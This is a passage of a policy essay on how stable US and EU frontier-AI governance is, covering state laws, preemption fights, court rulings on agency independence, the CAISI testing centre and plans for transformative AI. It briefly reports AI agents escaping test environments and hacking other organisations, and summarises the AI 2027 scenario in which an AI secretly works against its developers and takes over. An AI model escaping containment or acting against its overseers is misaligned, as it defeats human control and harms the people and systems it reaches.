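| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar transparency duties | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

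The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of $1 million per violation per day, so a breach that lasted a month could cost $30 million.

These laws have been more predictable than federal policy. Illinois companies, for example, will have had about 17 months between the governor's signature and the first year of audits. The laws also build on one another. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the June federal draft adopted and expanded the Illinois idea of independent audits.

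State laws keep disclosure requirements for developers steady, but they cannot stop the federal government from changing how it treats developers. States have no say over exports, military purchases or classified tests. SB 53 was in force throughout the June episode, but it could not help users in California who lost Fable 5 overnight.

### The fight over preemption

Republican leaders and the White House have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a large tax and spending bill. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

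On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed Commerce to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasted this with airlines, where Congress passed a statute that displaced state rules. Without such a statute for AI, the executive has to persuade a judge to block each state law separately.

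In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reports that the department argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That argument has little bearing on SB 53 and similar laws, which cover safety plans and incident reports. By June, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the administration's push for preemption as stalled in the courts.

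The threat to broadband money could still affect states that never face a lawsuit, because a legislature that expects to lose funding may drop a bill before anyone tests the threat in court. Nobody has measured how often this has happened.

Supporters of preemption argue that a patchwork of state laws burdens developers. Trump said that a company needing "50 different approvals from 50 different states" would have no chance, because one hostile state could stop it. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warned that fifty different laws would make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Anthropic backed SB 53 in 2025 but said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork.

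The argument has some force, because each state can initiate its own policy and a model available nationwide has to satisfy all of them. For frontier safety, though, the burden looks modest so far. A developer can satisfy both California and New York by reporting the most urgent incidents within 24 hours, as California requires, and all others within 72 hours. The costs would rise sharply if states made incompatible demands. This is most likely to happen with audits, since California is due to set up its own registry of AI auditors by 2029, and a lab could end up paying several approved auditors to examine the same safety plan.

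Opponents answer that states act when Congress doesn't. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told The New Republic (*This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027*) that the FRONTIER Act draws on the California and New York laws it would restrict. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance. The bill's sponsors have since narrowed the preemption provision.

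Preemption could make policy more or less stable, depending on what replaces the state laws. A detailed federal statute with several enforcers would give developers one durable set of rules. A statute that removed the state laws and left the replacement to the commerce secretary would let one official quickly change policy that legislatures change slowly. Trahan's reported revision avoids most of that danger because stricter state laws would stay in place, but it also gives developers much less of the uniformity they want.

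### What courts can make an agency explain

Courts steady policy mainly by making agencies justify changes. The classic case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Soon after Reagan took office, they cancelled the requirement because carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead, or given a reason for not doing so.

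Justice Rehnquist agreed about the airbags but wrote in a partial dissent that a change of president is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider its rules. The later cases on television swearing and DACA follow the same pattern. An agency may change its policy because voters chose a new president, but it must consider the obvious alternatives and the effect on people who relied on the old rule.

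In 2024 the Court added another source of stability by leaving agencies less room to reverse their readings of statutes with each election. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if it reversed the previous administration's reading. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

Most AI policy since 2025 has taken forms that largely escape these rules:

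- **Export control letters.** The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.
- **Contracts.** Agencies need not give public notice or take comments on contract matters, and judges are reluctant to tell the government what to buy.
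- **Voluntary agreements.** A company that signs one has consented, and outsiders who dislike the terms usually cannot show the kind of injury that would let them sue.
- **Presidential orders.** The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own decisions.

An administration that wants to avoid judicial review therefore has a reason to prefer these instruments to published rules. This is unfortunate because the Administrative Procedure Act puts the heaviest demands on published rules, which companies find easiest to plan around. Congress could correct this by removing the exemption for letters that restrict access to AI models, perhaps with a delay of a few weeks for emergencies.

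Even where a court has power, its protection can be incomplete. In March 2026, a judge blocked most of the measures against Anthropic within a month, but another court later upheld one of them under a different law.

Courts can also change AI policy unexpectedly. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November 2026 to halt further development. A judge who granted that request would change AI policy more than any president has, and would have no AI safety statute to apply.

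### The EU's powers and its delays

The EU's AI Act is the main source of frontier AI rules that no American official can repeal. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the European market, and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, far more than the American states' fines.

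The Commission may use these powers soon. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission had reportedly been asking them since at least mid-October how they contain and test their models.

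The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before release, and some lawyers think it therefore doesn't cover the incidents. The Commission could argue that an agent that hacks a real company is no longer just part of a test. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate the products American companies sell in Europe but not some of the most dangerous things they do before selling them.

The EU has also changed its timetable. The code of practice that explains the duties for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, about two months late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. European businesses had lobbied for a delay, and critics saw the proposal as giving in to them and to Washington.

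The postponement still compares well with most of the American changes on the four questions used earlier. The Commission gave a reason, and anyone could check that the standards it cited were missing. The dates were in a statute, so changing them required the consent of the European Parliament and the member governments, and companies could follow the argument for months. The delay hurt firms that had prepared early for the original date and people whom the rules would have protected sooner.

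European rules can steady American companies' behaviour at home when it is cheaper to follow one set of safety procedures everywhere. A developer that already writes risk assessments for EU regulators loses little by continuing them after a president revokes an order. But the developer can also withhold a model from Europe. And when a US government order took Fable 5 offline in June, the European Commission could do nothing for European users.

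## Can an AI agency be shielded from the president?

The American departments that control AI exports, military purchases and model testing all answer to the president. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled out most agencies whose leaders the president cannot freely dismiss, which limits Congress's ability to give such an agency some of the departments' powers. Congress had long used agencies of this kind in fields such as nuclear energy and product safety.

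### The independent commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), created in 1914, shows how the design worked. It has five commissioners, who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They also had for-cause removal protection, so the president could dismiss them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but not for disagreeing about policy.

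On a commission with five seats and seven-year terms, about three terms expire during a four-year presidency. A new president's party usually gains a majority sooner, because the outgoing chair customarily resigns, as Lina Khan did at the Federal Trade Commission in early 2025. But the other party's members stay on and can publicly object to decisions. The Federal Reserve changes more slowly. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, so only about two terms expire in each presidential term.

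The whole design depends on removal protection. A president who can dismiss members at will doesn't have to wait for anyone's term to end.

### Why the Supreme Court ended the FTC's protection

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from being removed without cause. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

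Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them. He found support in the First Congress, which accepted in 1789 that presidents could remove department heads. He also argued that voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge, and that agencies outside the president's control tend to become more dependent on Congress, not free of politics.

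The 1935 decision treated the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts rejected that description. The FTC administers about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies, and he counted all of this as executive power.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that Congress and presidents of both parties had been creating independent agencies for about 140 years, and that the Constitution leaves the question to them. She thought some decisions should depend on expertise and the public good, not on whom officeholders favour or dislike. The June order against Anthropic raised a similar concern.

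Roberts makes a good point about accountability, but elections are a slow remedy. Voters judge a president every four years, and they can punish a second-term president only through the party. An abrupt decision about a frontier model may cause harm within days.

The ruling also makes existing agencies more powerful tools for a president. Congress gave them broad powers partly because it expected them to be independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, noted that Congress might now need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back. He suggested that courts instead enforce stricter limits on how much power Congress can give agencies.

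### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, citing allegations that she made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the Fed. A lower court's order kept her in office, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend it. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court left her in office by five votes to four. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

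Roberts held that courts can review whether a president has valid cause to remove a governor, and that the governor must first get an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. Trump's post saying "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet that standard. The decision is interim. Trump can try again with a proper procedure, and the lower courts have yet to decide whether the allegations would justify removal.

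The Fed's constitutional exception rests on history. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 that the president did not control, and Congress chartered a similar one in 1816. Roberts saw the Fed as their successor. Sotomayor asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why monetary policy alone should escape the general rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, also saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

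### What this means for a "Fed for AI"

An AI regulator with the Fed's independence would need a similar exception, and no founding-era institution resembles such a regulator. Congress probably cannot solve this by having the Fed regulate AI. In a footnote, Roberts declined to approve any new regulatory powers for the Fed that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Jones Day's *SCOTUS* describes this as a ban, which slightly overstates the footnote.

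The table gives the likely position of several possible AI bodies. The rulings do not mention AI, so these are inferences from their reasoning.

| Possible body | Could its leaders keep protection from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| A commission that licenses models, writes binding rules or fines companies | Almost certainly not |
| The Federal Reserve, with new powers over AI | Probably not for those powers |
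| A testing centre whose director the commerce secretary appoints | Unclear; *Slaughter* did not settle the rules for lower-ranking officials |
| A body that only investigates and reports to Congress | Probably |
| A private evaluator | The president has no power to dismiss its leaders, but the government may control its licence |

The difficult cases lie between testing and regulating. A body that measures what a model can do and publishes the results appears to provide information, but its testing starts to look like executive power if a bad result automatically blocks the model's release.

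A commission could still have some value without removal protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require an agency to have a minimum number of members, or the votes of more than a bare majority, before it acts. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to restrict a model, at least one member from the minority party would have to agree.

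But a president can dismiss the minority-party members and leave their seats empty. By June 2026 the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans. A rule requiring four votes would then stop the agency from acting. This would protect companies from a sudden restriction, but it would also give a president who dislikes regulation an easy way to end it.

### CAISI, a technical body without protection

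CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, shows what can happen to an expert body that has little independence. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In early 2025 it expected cuts from Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, and most of its staff were still on probation. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explained that newly hired federal employees are much easier to dismiss than established ones. The institute avoided the cuts at first because it had expert staff and support from Congress and the technology industry, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025).

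In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name, but its work stayed largely the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. CAISI, as it is now called, kept testing models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

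Its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, within days. Some officials thought the administration's dispute with Anthropic was the reason. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, took over but resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November CAISI still had only an acting director, Arvind Raman, who also runs its parent institute, NIST.

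White House officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The officials, who included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had already made CAISI take down the May announcement. Some officials saw this as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more say over model testing, and others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

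Officials had some reason for caution, because a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. But they could have withheld the dangerous details and published the rest. The reports stopped at about the time of Commerce's order against Anthropic, so the public had no independent assessment of the jailbreak when one would have been most useful. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, but the reports had not resumed by November.

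That month, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI. Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The legal position is unchanged, since the commerce secretary already answers to the president. In practice, though, White House staff could influence a finding before the Commerce Department has decided what to do with it.

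The Associated Press described other people who thought closeness to Trump could bring CAISI more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Britain's experience gives this view some support, since its institute grew out of a 2023 taskforce that had £100 million and a chair who reported to the prime minister. In Washington, David Sacks stopped the May executive order with one phone call, while CAISI could not keep its own announcement online.

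Access and independence therefore partly compete. A testing centre has little effect unless powerful people listen to it, but if it depends on the president's goodwill, it has a reason to avoid unwelcome results. A legal duty to publish would reduce this conflict, because CAISI could brief the White House first without letting it decide whether the public sees the findings.

### The evidence from central banks

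Central banks are the best-studied example of institutions shielded from political pressure. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries over 1955–1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and 7.6% in New Zealand and 8.5% in Spain, which had some of the least independent. Independence had no clear link with economic growth, so countries with independent central banks seemed to get lower inflation without slower growth.

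Critics doubted that independence caused the difference. Adam Posen argued that a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation could produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that legal independence explained little of the difference in inflation once they accounted for other national features, such as openness to trade and government debt.

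More recently, Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, measured political pressure directly by counting personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. He used Richard Nixon's push for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election to separate pressure from ordinary meetings. In a 2024 paper, he estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's would eventually raise prices by roughly 8% with no lasting benefit to output. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of countries, but it depends heavily on one president.

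These studies suggest that political pressure can do real harm and that legally guaranteeing independence is only part of the remedy. Nixon pressured the Fed even though it had for-cause protection throughout his presidency.

### Does the comparison fit AI?

Presidents face a similar temptation in monetary policy and AI policy. Cheap credit before an election brings quick benefits and later inflation. Releasing an AI model quickly can bring investment and publicity now, while some of the dangers appear only after the president has left office.

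But monetary policy has a target that anyone can check. The Fed aims for 2% inflation, and official figures come out every month. AI safety has no equivalent. A year without a catastrophe could mean that the regulator did well, that the models were harmless or that everyone was lucky. An independent AI agency could therefore fail for years before anyone noticed.

Even narrow tests are difficult. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. If testers check only whether an agent booked the right flight, they can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

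The case for independence is strongest for factual findings. Testers can investigate whether a model helps a novice make a chemical weapon, and others can check their results. Deciding how long to delay a useful model because of that risk means weighing competing values, and elected leaders have a better claim to do that. This division also fits the recent rulings, which allow more protection for people who gather information than for people who give orders.

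### What Congress can still do

Congress could require CAISI by law to test certain models and publish a summary by a fixed date, with sensitive details going to congressional committees. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must do their work. The president could still appoint a loyal director, but suppressing a report would then require breaking the law rather than just giving an instruction.

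The House Science Committee has voted 29–0 for a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for 2027–2032 (Roll Call, 2026). A broader House draft offered $300 million over three years and higher pay for technical experts (Cybersecurity Dive), but the commerce secretary would appoint the director (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Either bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but Congress would still decide each year how much of the authorised money to provide.

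One way to shield an AI agency is to **secure its funding**. The Fed funds itself, so it doesn't need an annual budget from Congress. Fees from AI developers could give a testing centre similar security, though the centre might then hesitate to upset the companies that pay them. Secure funding also doesn't help if the agency's head turns it down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Fed, but in February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

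Protecting its staff can partly shield an agency. Civil-service rules make it harder to dismiss established employees for reporting unwelcome results. These protections are less secure than they were, because *Slaughter* left open whether they limit the president's power too. They also do little for a new centre full of probationary employees.

Congress could create an AI testing office alongside its existing auditors and researchers. This would be the legally safest route to independence, because Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. The office could not order a company to withdraw a model, and it would need a law or a congressional subpoena to get access to one. It would also depend on Congress, which closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by cutting off its funds.

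The president may challenge even this arrangement. Trump tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court let Perlmutter stay while the case continued, without deciding who was right.

Private evaluators can publish test results for AI models when an agency has stopped publishing its own. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published a chemistry test that it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 questions and that Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. The best model got about 67% right, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

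The weakness of outside evaluators is that developers can limit their access or stop hiring them. The White House accord relies on outside auditors chosen by the companies, and the new Super Intelligence Force may let the industry set up its own standards body, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to be assessed by licensed outside evaluators. But whoever issues the licences could also withdraw them, so the law would need to state the grounds for withdrawal and allow an appeal.

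These measures work better together. A statutory duty to publish protects the findings, a second tester makes it easier to notice if someone has altered them, and a body serving Congress can ask why the two testers' results differ.

### Who else might capture the agency?

An agency shielded from the president is still exposed to industry influence. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) objected that the 2025 reform made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" and moved it away from academics and civil society. OpenAI has lobbied to preserve and strengthen CAISI. Developers may respect its technical work, or they may prefer a friendly tester to a strict regulator.

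A president can sometimes correct this kind of influence by replacing an agency's leaders, which strong insulation would prevent. But the industry also has influence through the president, as the calls before the cancelled May order showed. Independence probably helps most when the agency must also disclose its meetings with companies, limit its staff's financial interests and let outside researchers check its methods.

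Shielding an agency from the president can also preserve honest mistakes. For example, a commission might keep an outdated computing threshold for years. Congress could limit the damage by requiring a review of such rules every two years, or by giving the agency itself an expiry date.

An expiry date lets a hostile president end an agency by vetoing its renewal. The first two national banks had 20-year charters, and in 1832 Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second, partly because he could not control it. Roberts blamed the lack of a central bank for much of the next 80 years of financial panics. Putting only an agency's rules up for review, rather than the agency itself, would avoid this risk.

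## Can plans for transformative AI rely on good leadership?

Congress can partly shield a testing centre from the president, but no testing centre could negotiate a treaty with China, merge rival companies' AI projects or decide whether to attack a foreign data centre. Several well-known plans for transformative AI depend on decisions of this size, and in the United States most of them would fall to the president. This suggests an argument:

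1. Some plans succeed only if national leaders act quickly, consistently and in the public interest.
2. The leaders in power at the time may not act that way.
3. Plans for transformative AI should therefore work without good leadership.

A reasonable reading of the conclusion is that a plan should still do some good, and little harm, when leaders behave badly. A stricter reading, that a plan must work without good decisions from anyone in power, would probably rule out every serious plan.

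### What four plans require of leaders

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay *IV. The Project* that the American government would take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. The project's leaders would face very hard choices, which might include whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety results while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen their model.

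Aschenbrenner thought the country would need this project "regardless of the Administration", but was not confident that the government would run it competently. The alternative seemed worse to him because it would leave military power with unelected chief executives. This is a serious reply to the argument above, since taking a decision away from the president may give it to the head of a company.

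*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. Researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, find signs that their newest AI is working against them, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives then votes on whether to keep using the AI. In one ending it votes 6–4 to continue, and AI later kills almost everyone. In the other, a shift of two votes makes it 6–4 to slow down, and humans keep control.

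The better ending also depends on a forceful president, who uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Some of the people now in charge fantasise about taking over the world, and the outcome depends partly on them not trying to do so.

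In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group recommended what it called Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The United States and China would agree to supervise AI chips jointly and let inspectors into each other's data centres. Companies could improve their models only up to a ceiling that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s companies would pause once their models were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those models to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, said the aim was to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

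Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the deal begins with a "hypothetical wise statesman president". In the scenario, America makes only good choices, while China and other countries are meant to behave as they really would.

The fourth plan is deterrence. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival getting close to dominance. The country could start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every country expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The plan requires leaders to recognise a dangerous project, make threats that rivals believe, and hold back when the alarm is false.

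| Plan | How long leaders must act well | What an abrupt change of mind could do |
|---|---|---|
| Government project | Several years | Redirect the whole national effort at once |
| Slowdown in *AI 2027* | Months, under great pressure | Put an unsafe model back to work |
| Plan A | More than a decade, in at least two countries | End the deal and restart the race |
| Deterrence by sabotage | As long as the rivalry lasts | Cause a needless attack, or convince rivals that none will come |

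### How fragile is Plan A?

Critics of Plan A have focused on its politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objected that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs. Under the plan, an American president would have to direct private laboratories, reorganise their computing power and bind the country to a long international agreement. But Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman also argued that inspections can show whether a country is keeping an agreement but cannot give its next leader a reason to keep it.

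The people who wrote Plan A do not expect it to happen. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published a long interview with Kokotajlo. Friedman reported that their individual estimates ranged from 3% to 15%, and that they thought the agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

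A calculation suggests why the second figure is so high. Even if each government has only a 3% chance of abandoning the deal in any year, the chance that both keep it for ten years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance that it fails. Astral Codex Ten made a similar point from history. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

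The plan includes some protection against a breakdown of the deal. China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its in Mongolia, where the other country could more easily seize them, according to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. If the deal ended, each side would destroy its own computers to stop the other from seizing them, so neither could race ahead with the computing power it had gained since the deal began. Friedman thought this could backfire, because a false alarm would give both sides a reason to act first.

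These measures protect each country against bad faith by the other, but they do much less to protect Americans against bad judgement by their own president, which the scenario assumes won't happen.

Defenders reply that a plan can be worth having even if today's leaders would reject it. Astral Codex Ten described Plan A as a floor, meaning that anyone who proposes a different policy should explain how it would turn out better. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi (2026) told people who thought America would never agree to the plan that they should start working on an alternative. The post also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who thinks that even a partial or badly executed version would help, because much of the benefit comes from verification and openness about research.

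Greenblatt's point is the stronger defence, since a plan that helps even if leaders carry out only half of it depends much less on good leadership. Kokotajlo has moved in that direction too. In the interview, he favoured regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. One proposal would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

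### Do individual leaders matter?

The second premise would matter little if institutions and circumstances decided everything. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this in a 2005 paper, *Do Leaders Matter?* A bad economy can itself bring down a leader, so comparing growth under different leaders would prove little. They instead studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, when the timing had nothing to do with the economy, and asked whether growth changed more around these deaths than it normally would.

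Jones and Olken found that a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality, a typical gap between two leaders, changed annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strongest in autocracies with few limits on the leader's power. They found no clear effect in democracies.

The study shows that leaders can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how to identify good ones in advance. William Easterly and Steven Pennings later found that average growth during a leader's term is a poor guide to what that leader contributed. Leaders can also affect AI more directly than they affect growth, because a single order can take an AI model offline, while a country's growth depends on millions of private decisions.

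The finding about democracies, like the budget studies discussed earlier, has little bearing on US policy that one department can make by letter. In AI policy, the United States may resemble the countries where Jones and Olken found that individual leaders mattered most.

### Kennedy, nuclear launch and Operation Warp Speed

Within eighteen months, John F. Kennedy made one of the worst American foreign policy decisions of the period and one of the best. In April 1961 he approved the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba after the few people who knew the plan had given it little independent scrutiny. In October 1962, during the missile crisis, he relied on the committee described earlier. The better process explains only part of the improvement, because Kennedy had also learned from the first failure.

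Luck played a part as well. On 27 October 1962 American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded him not to. Kennedy's committee didn't know about the torpedo, so it could not take that danger into account. Officials dealing with a new AI model may also be unaware of some of the dangers it poses.

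American nuclear command is an example of a government putting speed first. Enemy missiles could arrive within about half an hour, leaving the president only minutes to decide, so the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Officers check that the order is authentic and can refuse one that is clearly illegal.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recommends mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. The comparison is misleading because the nuclear system is designed to stop everyone below the president from using the weapons without permission, and it provides almost no check on the president.

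Officials have sometimes improvised checks on a president. In Richard Nixon's last days in office in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him before carrying out unusual orders, although he had no legal power to block a nuclear launch. Such informal checks depend on who holds the job.

In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before the United States used nuclear weapons first, the defense secretary would have to certify that the order was authentic and the attorney general that it was legal. The president could still retaliate alone, because retaliation may leave no time for consultation, while starting a nuclear war usually would. Some AI decisions also allow more time than others. The government might have only minutes to stop an AI agent that is attacking hospitals, but merging the country's AI companies would take months, which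 leaves time to ask Congress.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, worked differently. The Trump administration announced it in May 2020 and put two people in charge: Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive, and Gustave Perna, an Army general who handled logistics. They had more than $10 billion and a clear goal. They backed several vaccines based on different technologies and paid manufacturers to start production before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

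The work continued even as the president publicly contradicted health officials. In September 2020 Trump said the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was mistaken about when most Americans could get a vaccine. In October the Food and Drug Administration asked for about two months of safety data on trial volunteers, which made approval before the election very unlikely. Trump called this a "political hit job", but the agency kept the standard.

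Warp Speed shows that a delegated programme can succeed under a president whose public positions shift. But Trump wanted a vaccine throughout and disagreed mainly about timing. The programme also worked mainly by spending money, which companies were glad to accept, whereas a programme to restrain AI development would have to give orders that companies and perhaps the president disliked. Vaccine delivery went much worse than development. About 3 million Americans had received a first dose by the end of 2020, against a target of 20 million. Warp Speed helped to prove mRNA vaccines, but this did not protect them from later politics, and in August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects.

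The closest use of this model in AI is probably defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies use. The goal is fairly easy to measure, several teams could attempt it in different ways, and few leaders of any party would oppose it.

### A portfolio of plans

One response to uncertain leadership is to prepare several plans. Suppose an ambitious plan would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points under good leadership but raise it by 5 points under bad leadership, while a modest plan would lower the chance by 3 points either way. The ambitious plan is better on average only if the probability of good leadership exceeds about 53%. Below that, the modest plan is better, though it may still be worth preparing the ambitious one in case a suitable leader appears.

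Whistleblower protection would be useful under almost any president, while devices for checking what a data centre is doing matter most if the United States and China reach an agreement. Engineers need to develop those devices before the two countries can sign an agreement.

The weakness of a portfolio is that some plans conflict. The AI Futures Project also describes a Plan B, in which the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time. A president who tried this would find it much harder to persuade China to accept American inspectors. A government therefore sometimes has to choose between plans, and that choice again depends on its leader.

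### Building capacity before using it

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments build expertise now and leave detailed rules for later. They argue that expertise takes years to build, so a government that waits for proof of danger will start too late. They also think that if there is a real chance of transformative AI, governments should spend almost without limit on anything that makes the transition safer without slowing innovation.

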